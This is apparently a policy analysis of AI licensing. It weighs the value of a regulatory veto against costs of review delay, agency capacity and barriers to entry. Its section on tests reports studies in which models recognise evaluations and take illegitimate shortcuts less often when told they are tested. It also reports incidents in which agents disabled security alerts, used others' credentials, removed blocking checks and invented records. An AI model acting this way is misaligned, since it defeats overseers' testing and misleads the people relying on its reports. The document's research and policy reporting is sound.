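A drug regulator approves a molecule that is the same for every patient, so the regulator can combine results from thousands of patients. As Carpenter and Ezell point out, AI has no equally stable unit. Developers and their customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and either change can make it more dangerous. Officials must then decide when a modified model counts as a new one, and test results for one version may not apply to the next. The licensing option treats a substantial modification as a new model, but it covers only developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI. It probably wouldn't cover a small company that adds dangerous tools to someone else's model.

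Other developers might ignore the rule. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an essay written when GPT-4 was a leading model, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that malicious developers won't apply for a license, so governments would have to watch data centers for unlicensed training. They argue that this surveillance would have to become more intrusive and international as training gets cheaper.

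Their evidence is that the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $23 million in seven years. They also estimate that Falcon, then one of the best open models, cost less than $1 million to train. It used 384 chips for 60 days, which would cost about $0.8 million at the lowest rental price they quote and $2.3 million at the highest.

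The cost of matching an old model can fall while the cost of building a leading one rises. Carpenter and Ezell note that frontier training costs have been growing quickly, which leaves fewer companies to watch. Frontier training also takes so much computing power that data-center operators could notice an unreported run. Carpenter and Ezell concede that better algorithms could still let many small organizations enter the field. Enforcement therefore looks feasible for the newest models but gets harder as any given ability becomes cheaper to reproduce.

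Narayanan and Kapoor say that licensing would gain "a few years of time" at most. This weakens the case for a license less than it seems to, because three years of the veto are worth $45 billion before discounting in the running example, and defenders could use the time to fix software or stockpile vaccines. The objection becomes serious if the agency keeps requiring licenses for abilities that anyone can already obtain, since the costs would continue without the benefit.

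Their criticism also applies mainly to a license to build models. A deployment license is easier to enforce against a company that wants to sell openly, but it does nothing about a group that trains a model for its own use.

### Which incidents of 2026 a license could have stopped

The July breach of Hugging Face, the most serious agent incident of 2026, began in an internal test of an unreleased model, so only a rule on training or internal use could have applied to it.

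The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and an incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing".

Another OpenAI agent turned off security alerts inside the company. A user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent took this to include the alerts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). A deployment license would not have applied to this case either.

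The workaround for Fable 5's safeguards involved a released model, so a license would have applied. But a licensing office would probably have relied on the kind of testing that officials and Anthropic did before the launch, so it could have missed the same flaw.

None of these cases was a catastrophe, and there are too few of them to show where one would start. But they cast doubt on the 95% coverage in the running example, where nearly all of the risk comes from released models. The deployment veto's yearly value falls by about $1.5 billion for each tenth of the total risk that arises before release rather than after.

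### Whether tests reveal the danger

A review can detect danger only if a model behaves in tests much as it does in use. This is becoming harder to ensure because models increasingly recognize tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given one transcript of each kind, the model rates the test as more test-like 89% of the time.

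Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and for each of the three American developers, the newest model scored higher than the older ones. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within months.

These scores measure what models can do when asked. The evidence is mixed on whether they act on that knowledge. The clearest sign of gaming comes from a post on the forum LessWrong, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which tested Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. For the older Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author did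 the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found a gap in the other direction when they compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real coding work. Infobae reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Success depended on the purpose the models attributed to the test. They succeeded in 61% of attempts where they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but in only 23% where they took it to be about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers caution that they could match test cases with real ones only roughly.

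*SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, found that one Chinese model acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. But suspicion did not systematically change outcomes. In one case, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response to a simulated test, then decided the testers probably wanted it to pour the liquid, and poured it.

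Because of test awareness, a model that behaves better under test may get a license it shouldn't have, and a model that misreads the test may be refused one without good reason. Based on eight experiments on 37 open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

Evaluators are trying to make tests more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that signs of test awareness were roughly 100 to 1,000 times as common in traditional alignment tests as in real use. These tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In simulations of real use, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. OpenAI warns that even simulations based on real conversations can be recognizable as tests if a simulated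 tool returns inconsistent answers.

Some tests may be impossible to disguise. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, uses the same testing software to run ordinary coding tasks and scenarios that give a model a chance to sabotage research. Evaluators can check whether the software or the task makes a model suspicious. The institute notes that a model could reasonably suspect that any very high-stakes task is a test, because developers probably don't yet use models for such work.

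OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and gives automated auditors a lot of computing power to search for failures. The auditors found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records. An agency could require such audits under either option.

A licensing review is more likely to detect some dangers than others. To judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, officials need to know what it can do, and skilled testers can push it hard to find out, though the model might deliberately underperform. Estimates of detection should be lower for the danger that a model would evade its developer's control, because officials would need to know how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

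If detection fell from 90% to 60% under both options, the license would remove 50% of the risk and the testing-and-stop option 40%, so the veto's value would fall from $15 billion to $10 billion a year. A default of refusal doesn't help when a dangerous model passes its tests cleanly, but it does when officials can see that the results are unreliable, because the developer then hasn't met its burden of proof. However, if an agency refused every model that could recognize a test, it might soon refuse all models.

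Tests also miss what nobody thought to test for, and disguising them better would not fix this. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing with the stress tests that regulators ran on financial firms before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

### Whether officials act and whether refusal works

A veto is valuable only if officials use it. Like the FAA after the Lion Air crash, a licensing office might hold back, especially if a large company was waiting to sell the model. If officials refused or restricted only 85% of the models they suspected instead of 95%, the veto's value would fall from $15 billion a year to about $7 billion.

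Conditions on a license also depend on enforcement. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of the 85 commitments they had made to study the drugs further. If an AI agency licensed a doubtful model on the promise of later tests, the developer could easily fail to complete them, and the model might be obsolete before anyone noticed.

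Even a firm refusal may not prevent the harm, because a thief can steal a refused model and use it, whereas a drug that the FDA rejects can sit on a shelf without endangering anyone. Other countries' mistakes also matter more with AI. A bad drug approved in Europe mostly harms Europeans, but an epidemic that begins with a foreign model's help can reach the United States. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common international rules would be more important for AI than for drugs.

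Opponents of licensing expect developers to move to the most lenient country. The history of drug regulation is somewhat reassuring, because European countries once had weaker standards than the United States and later moved toward the American ones. But FDA-style regulation took most of a century to develop, and an AI license would have to work much sooner.

Licensing might add some risk. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it would leave thousands of applications dependent on a few companies' models, so attackers could exploit one flaw in all of them. They don't estimate the size of this effect. If licensing raised the yearly chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe by only 0.05 percentage points, the added risk would cancel $5 billion of the veto's estimated $15 billion value.

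### What the veto deters

The four factors describe what happens to models after developers submit them, but a veto also affects what developers submit. Carpenter and Ezell explain that companies test more when a regulator's standard for release is higher than their own. A company that expects to need many more approvals also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust. This reason would be strong for AI developers, who release new models often.

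*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models a firm's decision to apply for approval. The firm knows more about its product than the regulator does, and the regulator has the higher standard. The firm can run up to two tests before it applies or gives up, and both sides see the results.

Suppose a product's quality is its chance of passing a test, and the regulator wants at least 41%. The firm already has private evidence equivalent to ten tests, with four passes for a better product and three for a weaker one. The table gives the best estimate of each product's quality after further tests.

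| Public test results | Better product | Weaker product |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 4/10 = 40% | 3/10 = 30% |
| One pass | 5/11 = 45% | 4/11 = 36% |
| One pass, one failure | 5/12 = 42% | 4/12 = 33% |
| Two passes | 6/12 = 50% | 5/12 = 42% |

After two passes, the regulator can approve either product. After only one, it wants to approve the better product and refuse the weaker one, but it can't tell them apart. If the weaker product is common enough, the regulator refuses some applications with one pass at random, just often enough that a firm with a weaker product no longer gains by applying early. Firms with the worst products give up, but some products slightly below the standard still get approved.

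This is encouraging if most of the risk comes from the worst models. But it assumes that developers know which of their models are dangerous, and they may know no more than the regulator about dangers that nobody has foreseen.

In the model, making applications more expensive also leads to more false approvals, because the regulator takes a firm's willingness to pay as a sign of quality. An AI agency that wanted to deter bad applications should therefore raise its standard of proof instead of its application costs.

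Drug records show how much selection can happen before companies apply for approval. Carpenter and Ting found that of 16,723 drugs tested on people, companies had submitted only 2,789, or 17%, to the FDA. An analyst can't attribute the rest to deterrence, since some were still in development and many others would have failed in trials under any regulator. AI developers would probably abandon a much smaller share of their models, because they have already paid for the training run by the time they apply for a deployment license. They are more likely to add safeguards.

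If the prospect of refusal led developers to remove a tenth of the risk before they applied, the license would remove 77.5% of the total (10% + 90% × 75%), adding $2.5 billion a year to its benefits. But the threat of a halt after release also deters carelessness, so the analyst can credit the veto only with the extra deterrence it provides.

### Putting a dollar figure on the loss

For deaths, agencies use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their chance of dying by one in 100,000, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the current figure for analyses with a base year of 2025. At this value, the $10 trillion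 catastrophe in the running example is equivalent to about 704,000 deaths.

Another reference point is the cost of Covid to the United States, which Cutler and Summers estimated in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (October 2020). They valued a forecast 625,000 deaths at $7 million each, then added lost output, lasting illness and a year of depression or anxiety for 80 million people. The total was about 90% of a year's national output. The think tank IFP repeated the exercise with later data in *Weighing the Cost of the Pandemic* (2022).

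| Loss, in trillions of dollars | Cutler and Summers | IFP |
|---|---|---|
| Lost output | 7.6 | 1.3 to 2.4 |
| Deaths | 4.4 | 3.3 to 6.5 |
| Lasting illness | 2.6 | 0.8 to 2.9 |
| Mental health | 1.6 | 2.3 to 6.3 |
| Lost education | Not counted | 0.8 to 1.7 |
| Relief programs | Not counted | 1.0 to 1.9 |
| Total | 16.1 | About 10 to 22 |

IFP's central estimate was also about $16 trillion, but the two estimates agree partly by luck, because the economy recovered much faster than forecasters had expected, while more people died and the damage to mental health was greater. The 2020 estimate also depends on the value placed on a life, and using $14.2 million for each death instead of $7 million would add about $4.5 trillion.

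The $10 trillion in the running example is near the low end of what Covid cost Americans, which makes it a reasonable figure for an AI-assisted epidemic. If the loss were $16 trillion, the veto would be worth $24 billion a year. Covid is a poor guide to the cost of a cyberattack or a loss of control over AI. The $10 trillion is 10,000 times the $1 billion that counts as a catastrophe under the two options, so an analyst can't multiply a forecast of the smaller event's probability by the larger event's cost.

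Neither anchor works for human extinction. Multiplying $14.2 million by about 340 million Americans gives roughly $4,800 trillion, and a one-in-48,000 yearly chance of that loss would equal the whole expected loss in the running example. But people's willingness to pay to reduce small risks to themselves is weak evidence of how to value the loss of everyone. The analyst should report extinction separately, because if it were added to the main estimate, a guess about a tiny probability could determine the result.

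OIRA may also object to putting any dollar figure on the loss. In January 2026, EPA stopped assigning dollar values to the health benefits of certain air-pollution rules, saying that they conveyed more certainty than the evidence supported. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* notes that the agency would still report the reductions in emissions. The case for caution is stronger for AI, where the probabilities are much less certain. But if an agency gave dollar figures for the costs of a license and none for its benefits, readers could easily conclude that the benefits were zero. The agency could instead report the number of deaths with the same expected cost, about 1,060 a year for the veto in the running example.

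## Estimating the cost of delay and the review capacity needed

In the running example, the veto's benefit is $15 billion a year, and the main cost to set against it is delay. Delay cost is the value that users and producers lose because an improvement reaches them late:

delay cost = yearly value of the improvement × years of delay

Together, the 12 models add $72 billion a year, so delaying them all by a month costs US residents $6 billion. The analyst needs evidence on how much a new model adds and how long the agency would take to decide.

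### Lost value and lost sales

Delaying a new model costs users the difference in value between it and whatever they use while they wait. Suppose a customer would get $100 worth of use a month from a new model and $90 from an American rival's older one, and each costs $20 a month. While officials review the new model, she buys the older one. The developer loses a $20 sale but the rival gains it, so the lost sale is largely a transfer within the United States. The cost of the delay is the $10 of value she goes without each month. Counting the lost sale instead would double the estimate, and counting the new model's whole value would make it ten times too large.

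The analyst should also count any profit producers lose because customers who would have bought the new model buy nothing, and any savings they forgo if the new model is cheaper to run. If a sale goes to a foreign rival, the profit on it counts as a loss in the main totals, because they leave out foreigners' gains. The rest of the revenue is not a loss, since the chips and electricity the developer would have used can serve other customers.

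### What consumers gain from generative AI

No study here measures what a single new model adds. Economists have instead estimated the consumer surplus from all generative AI tools, which is the most users would pay for them minus what they do pay. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated it at $97 billion for Americans in 2024, in a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

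Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, explain the method and give newer figures. In March 2026 they asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one sum, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers, showing what share of users would keep the tools at each price. The area under the curve, up to $500, is the average value per user, and the total follows from it:

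consumer surplus per year = average monthly value per user × number of users × 12

| Date | Average monthly value per user | Users | Surplus per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $98 | 82.3 million | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | $98 | 98.8 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | 115.3 million | $172 billion |
| July 2026 | Slightly less than in March | More than in March | $183 billion |

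The 2024 inputs come from slides by Collis, and the latest total comes from Nguyen in *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page that tracks the estimates.

The totals could be too low, because about one user in eight refused even $500 and the count of users excludes people over 64. They could also be too high, because the choice was hypothetical and people may answer such questions carelessly. The average depends heavily on a minority of enthusiasts. In March 2026, half of users would have given up the tools for about $11 a month.

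These figures also measure the loss of every AI tool, whereas people waiting for a new model still have the old ones. Applying a 90-day delay to the whole $183 billion would greatly overstate the cost, at $45 billion. A better guide is the surplus's yearly growth, which was $67 billion between July 2025 and July 2026, close to the $72 billion that the 12 releases add in the running example.

The match is partly luck, because much of the growth came from new users. Between July 2025 and March 2026 the surplus grew by $56 billion, but without new users it would have grown by only about $31 billion. From March to July the value per user fell slightly, even though Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. The newest users may care less about the tools, or the latest models may add little to everyday chatbot use. But the surveys leave out developers' profits and probably miss much of what employers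 gain. A value of $6 billion per release is therefore plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the surveys.

Revenue is easier to observe but is a poor substitute. Three-quarters of the users in the March survey had no paid subscription, so subscription revenue leaves out whatever they gain. Collis and Brynjolfsson compared their $97 billion estimate for 2024 with about $7 billion in US revenue. For 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a forecast of $14.2 billion in worldwide revenue from the research firm Gartner. Revenue can also overstate the cost of delay, as with the customer who lost $10 of value when the developer lost a $20 sale.

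### Review time and product life

Some models would lose their lead before a typical review ended. A 90-day review takes almost 13 weeks. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the top position on it changed hands 17 times, and the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

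The short time a model stays in the lead matters more to its developer than to the country. If only one model were delayed 90 days while rivals released theirs freely, a better model would typically arrive after seven weeks. If everyone then switched to it, residents would lose about $0.8 billion from the delay instead of $1.5 billion. But licensing would delay the rival's model too, so residents would wait the full 90 days for each improvement. Models also stay useful after losing the lead, so the seven-week figure does not measure how long people use them.

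Unequal waits could also let the agency decide which company led the market, for example if one review took 60 days and another 120. Most of the lost sales would be a transfer, but developers' spending on lobbying for a faster review would be a real cost. Castro expects AI companies under such a system to compete less on technical merit and more on their position with regulators.

### The objection that review is too slow

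Castro, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, objects that developers often work in cycles of months while federal reviews are slower and less flexible. He points out that the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. He expects delays, uncertainty and compliance costs to discourage developers from experimenting.

Much of that time isn't delay, because the review overlaps with development, as it did with the 737 MAX. If an AI developer applied 60 days before its model was ready, a 90-day review would delay release by 30 days, and the yearly cost in the running example would fall from $17.8 billion to $5.9 billion.

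Government testers already work this way to some extent. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, so officials can measure dangerous abilities while the developer is still working on the safeguards. Officials would still have to test the finished product, and late changes to the model could force them to repeat earlier tests. NuScale's review became more laborious for a similar reason.

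Castro's point about uncertainty is harder to answer. A developer can overlap its work with a review of known length, but if the review might take one month or six, the developer can't tell customers when to expect the model or know how much computing capacity to reserve. The analyst should therefore report the spread of likely waits as well as the average.

Some of the delay may also be useful, because it gives defenders time to fix software before attackers get a stronger model. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that on October 22, 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites to protect them after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. With more warning, some of them might have fixed the flaws without shutting anything down. In the running example, a 90-day head start would be worth the $1.5 billion cost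 of delaying one model if it lowered the chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe by about one in 6,800.

However, defenders gain little from a delay unless they can use the model during it. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. Castro adds that many critical systems already run on outdated or unpatched software. A delay won't help where owners don't install fixes. The 21 days of government access under the testing-and-stop option could give defenders some warning too, so the analyst should credit the license only with the time it adds beyond those 21 days.

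### Foreign competitors

Opponents of licensing count foreign progress during an American delay as a further cost. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, argued in October that slowing down would not stop adversaries from advancing, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Castro expects American companies to bear the compliance burden while foreign competitors face fewer constraints.

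The size of this cost depends on what the license delays. Under a deployment license, a developer could keep training its next model while officials reviewed the last one, so a three-month wait for release need not reduce the American technical lead by three months. But the developer would earn less and learn less from its users during the wait, which could slow later models. A training license would probably reduce the lead more. However, foreign developers may learn from American models after release, in which case a delay would slow them a little too.

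The size of the lead is also uncertain. The Institute for Progress includes it among the questions that policymakers need an expert government team to answer, and finds that such a team largely doesn't exist. The analyst should therefore report this cost separately from the main total and state how much of the lead she assumes each month of delay would erase. Her assumptions also need to be consistent, so if she expects Americans to switch to a foreign model during the wait, she can't assume that they go without the new abilities altogether.

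### From review capacity to delay

The 90-day figure is only the agency's target. The actual wait depends on review capacity, the number of applications an agency can decide in a year. The simplest model of a queue gives:

average time to a decision, in years = 1 / (yearly capacity − yearly applications)

With the 12 applications of the running example, the results are:

| Review capacity | Average time to a decision | Delay cost per year |
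|---|---|---|
| 13 | 12 months | $72 billion |
| 15 | 4 months | $24 billion |
| 18 | 2 months | $12 billion |
| 24 | 1 month | $6 billion |
| 36 | Half a month | $3 billion |

An agency that can decide 15 applications a year and receives 12 would still take an average of four months to decide each one. The review itself takes about 24 days on average. Applications spend the other 97 or so days in line because they arrive unevenly. Three may come in one month and none in the next, and reviewers can't use the quiet month to examine models that haven't been submitted yet.

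The formula assumes that applications arrive randomly and independently, and that most reviews are short but a few are very long. It also assumes that one team reviews one model at a time in order of arrival, that nobody withdraws an application, and that capacity stays above demand long enough for the average to settle.

Actual waits could be shorter or longer than these assumptions imply. If every review took the same time, the average wait at a capacity of 15 would fall from 122 days to 73. If developers rushed to respond to each other's releases, applications would bunch together and the wait would grow. If the same total capacity were divided among several teams, applicants would spend less time in line, but each review would take longer and the total wait would rise.

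Underestimating demand also lengthens delays. An agency that expected 12 applications and built capacity to review 18 would take four months on average, instead of two, if it received 15. If it received 18 or more, the average wait would keep growing.

The costs in the table are for the entire wait. Under the current-practice baseline, developers already wait 13 to 43 days, so a license that took two months would add $3.5 billion to $9.4 billion a year instead of $12 billion.

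Spare capacity is cheap compared with delay. If each additional decision per year costs *k* dollars, the total cost of delay and review is lowest when:

capacity = 12 + √($72 billion / *k*)

Even at $50 million per decision, this gives a capacity of about 50, and reviewers would be idle roughly three-quarters of the time. The formula overstates the capacity needed, because it implies an average review of one week, and some tests take longer than that however many people work on them. Still, an agency that kept its reviewers fully busy would almost certainly be too small.

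### What the existing agencies could handle

CAISI, now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the closest thing the United States has to a licensing office for AI. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work with far more money, but neither body has the power to refuse a model.

| | CAISI | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Perhaps 30 to 40 | 100 or more |
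| Yearly budget | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan | About $80 million to $90 million |
| Planned increase | White House request for $27 million in fiscal 2027 | An additional £120 million, announced in October 2026 |
| Technical pay | About $195,000 in a cost estimate for expanding it | £65,000 to £145,000 |
| Published evidence of speed | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | Findings on Mythos six days after its announcement |

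CAISI's staff figure is inferred from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has more than three times as many people. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the institute's staff at roughly 100, while the institute itself reports more than 100 technical staff, plus others in policy and operations.

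The British institute's budget is also an inference. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of that budget, and Transformer puts the institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's $15 million. The figure for the increase comes from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which doesn't state how many years the increase covers.

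CAISI has completed 40 evaluations since its founding in 2023, or about 16 a year, although the recent pace may be faster. If a licensing decision took as much work as an evaluation, the average wait would be three months and cost $18 billion a year. But a licensing office would also have to check the developer's evidence, negotiate conditions and write reasons that could withstand an appeal. If that doubled the work, capacity would fall to eight decisions a year, and the backlog would grow by four models a year.

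Some testing can be quick. The British institute's red team, which attacks models to find weaknesses, needed about six hours to get hacking advice from a new ChatGPT model. But finding one flaw is much easier than showing that no serious flaw remains. The institute warned in July that cheap tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

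A licensing office that makes 18 decisions a year would need roughly 72 technical staff if each decision takes four staff-years, such as 24 people working for two months. The Institute for Progress estimates the full cost of each employee at about $350,000 a year, so the staff would cost about $25 million a year, before computing and other expenses. If AI reviews took as many hours as NuScale's, the agency would need about 2,500 people and almost $900 million a year, which is still less than a tenth of the $12 billion delay cost at this capacity.

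Proposed budgets are much smaller. A House bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Representative Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI needs $84 million for its existing tasks, which don't include licensing. In the running example, $84 million is the cost of about ten hours of delay for all 12 models. User fees could cover this amount, as they already cover part of the cost of drug reviews. Castro also wants more money for CAISI, but for voluntary testing instead of licensing.

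Hiring may be harder than finding the money. The $195,000 salary is at the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, and the highest British salary is worth about the same. Many of the British institute's employees turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies, according to The New York Times. Some experts will accept lower pay for a few years of public service, but an agency that relied on them would keep losing experienced reviewers. The agency could let developers' own staff run tests, but that would carry the risks that became clear at Boeing.

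Political instability makes hiring harder still. The White House removed CAISI's new director in April after four days, and his successor resigned within months. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, and Transformer found that the agency's evaluations had little influence on the June suspensions. Britain's institute was also disrupted when the government disbanded its parent department in July. Computer Weekly reports that one member of the House of Lords warned that a new department would need 12 months to settle in, which he equated with three generations of frontier models.

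A licensing requirement that took effect before the agency was ready could be very expensive. If the agency could decide only eight applications a year, about eight models would be waiting after two years, at a cost to residents of $4 billion a month. Congress could instead delay the requirement until the agency had shown, through voluntary reviews, that it could decide 18 applications a year. But a president who opposed licensing could then block it by refusing to hire staff. A fixed start date would remove that option but bring back the risk of a backlog.

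## Estimating the cost of barriers to entry

The delay estimate covers models that developers finish and submit. A licensing requirement can also stop a company from entering the market. The resulting loss is harder to measure because a company that never enters has no sales or review times to study.

### What keeps new companies out

An application costs about as much for a small developer as for a large one, because staff have to run the tests, write up the evidence and answer officials' questions whatever the model cost to train. If an application costs $20 million, it adds 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run and 20% to the cost of a $100 million run. All 12 applications in the running example would cost $240 million a year, little more than the cost of delaying all 12 models by one day. The fixed cost therefore matters mainly when it changes which developers apply.

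The $20 million is hypothetical, but some approvals cost more. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, cites a survey of 204 medical-device firms, most of them at an early stage, in which getting through FDA review cost an average of $24 million for a moderate-risk device and $75 million for a high-risk one. A $75 million license application would add 75% to the cost of the smaller training run. Established developers could also reuse much of one application in the next, while a newcomer would have to learn the process on its first model.

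Uncertain timing deters investors, who must keep a startup going until it can sell something. In the queue model used to estimate delay, the chance of waiting longer than *t* months is:

chance = e^(−*t* / average wait in months)

If the average wait for a license is four months, 22% of applicants wait more than six months, compared with 5% if the average is two months. A large developer can earn revenue from its older models while it waits, but a startup with six months of cash may have to close or sell itself. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* reports that uncertainty about regulation discourages investment, especially among smaller firms, and that delaying investment can be rational when a firm can't recover what it spends. This applies to training runs, because developers can't recover the money they spend on them.

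The agency's standards may also favor existing methods. Officials writing them will study the companies they already know, and may require a particular kind of filter or a test designed for chatbots. A company with a different approach would then have to persuade officials that its evidence was just as good. The agency could instead set safety goals, as the FAA did for small airplanes, but applicants would be less sure what officials would accept.

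### Which losses count

Some of what a startup loses is a transfer, meaning that one American gains what another loses. If a license keeps out a startup that would have made $200 million a year in profit, and American incumbents make it instead, the country is no poorer. Agencies following the 2003 circular leave transfers out of costs and benefits and discuss them separately.

Higher prices are partly a transfer and partly a real cost. Suppose a startup's entry would lower the price of an AI service from $20 to $16 a month and raise the number of subscribers from 10 million to 11 million. Without the startup, the 10 million pay an extra $480 million a year, which is a transfer to the developers. The other million go without a service that they value at $18 a month on average and that costs $10 a month to provide. The real cost is the $8 a month lost on each of them, or $96 million a year.

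Lost variety is a real cost to people whom the missing product would have suited better. Measuring that cost by counting missing products overstates it, as it did with coronary stents. Abandoned innovation may be the largest cost because it includes the lost value of later products that would have built on the missing one.

Adding separate estimates for prices, variety and innovation would count some losses twice. Suppose the startup's model would have added $600 million a year in value to residents. People would have valued it partly because it was cheaper or suited them better, so the $600 million may already include the $96 million and the value of the extra choice. It is safer to estimate the market's total value with and without the startup, and count only the difference.

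Abandoned models can also be double-counted in the delay estimate. If the license led a developer to abandon one of the 12 models in the running example, the analyst should subtract the $1.5 billion cost of delaying that model for 90 days before adding the loss from abandonment. That loss could be as much as $6 billion for a year, but only about $0.8 billion if a rival released an equally good model seven weeks later.

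### How FDA rules affected small firms

The largest companies can gain from strict rules even when the rules make their own research less productive. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, studied how FDA regulation affected drug companies with different levels of research spending, using British productivity trends to estimate what would have happened without the American rules. Smaller American companies suffered "devastating reductions" in research productivity. The largest suffered moderate ones, but apparently gained more in sales from weaker competition than they lost from less productive research.

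Much of the large companies' gain was probably a transfer from their rivals and customers, while the research that smaller companies never completed was a real cost. The comparison depends on Britain being a good guide to what would have happened in America. If drug research was becoming more expensive in ways that hurt small American companies more than British ones, Thomas's method would wrongly attribute that harm to the FDA.

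Approval can put the first product of its kind at a disadvantage. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first high-risk medical device of each kind spent 34% longer in approval than the devices that followed it. The difference was 7.2 months, which implies roughly 28 months instead of 21. By Stern's rough calculation, this delay costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market. She also found that small firms were less likely to be pioneers.

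Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* describes an earlier version of Stern's study, based on 30 years of FDA data. In that version, the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. If such firms made up 40% of followers, for example, they would make up 19% to 30% of pioneers. Slow approval may not have caused the whole gap, because the expense of inventing a new kind of device may also deter small firms.

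The reviews seem to have been long because neither the FDA nor the pioneers knew what evidence an application should contain, not because the technology was new. After the agency published guidance on nine kinds of device, approval times for later applicants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. An AI agency could therefore lower this barrier fairly cheaply by publishing a list of the tests and evidence it wants before it accepts applications. But officials often learn what to ask for by reviewing the first product, so developers of models with new abilities would probably still wait longest.

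Rogers studied what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for some established types of device, comparing them with similar types whose rules stayed the same.

| Change in the rules | New firms entering | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| From full approval, with clinical evidence, to a lighter review of similarity to an existing device | Up 600% | Patent filings and FDA submissions up 140% to 315% |
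| From that lighter review to little more than registration | Up 72% | Prices of outpatient procedures using the devices down 32% |

Innovation increased most among smaller and less experienced firms. The 600% figure may be so large because few firms entered under the old rules. The move to registration is more like removing a license, and it had a much smaller effect on entry.

Serious injuries and malfunctions did not rise significantly after the move to a lighter review, and they fell after the move to registration. Rogers attributes part of that fall to lawsuits, because firms could no longer cite FDA clearance in their defense. Relaxing the rules for frontier AI probably would not produce the same results. Engineers already understood how most of these devices failed, and Rogers warns that relaxing the rules earlier in a technology's life can increase risk.

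Studies of regulation in general find smaller effects. *Regulation, entrepreneurship, and firm size* (Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards, 2022) found that a 10% increase in an industry's regulatory restrictions is associated with 0.5% fewer firms of every size, and with 0.6% lower employment at small firms only. These are correlations, and a license is much more severe than most restrictions. But the findings are a reason not to assume that every new rule will eliminate small competitors.

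### Exempting small developers

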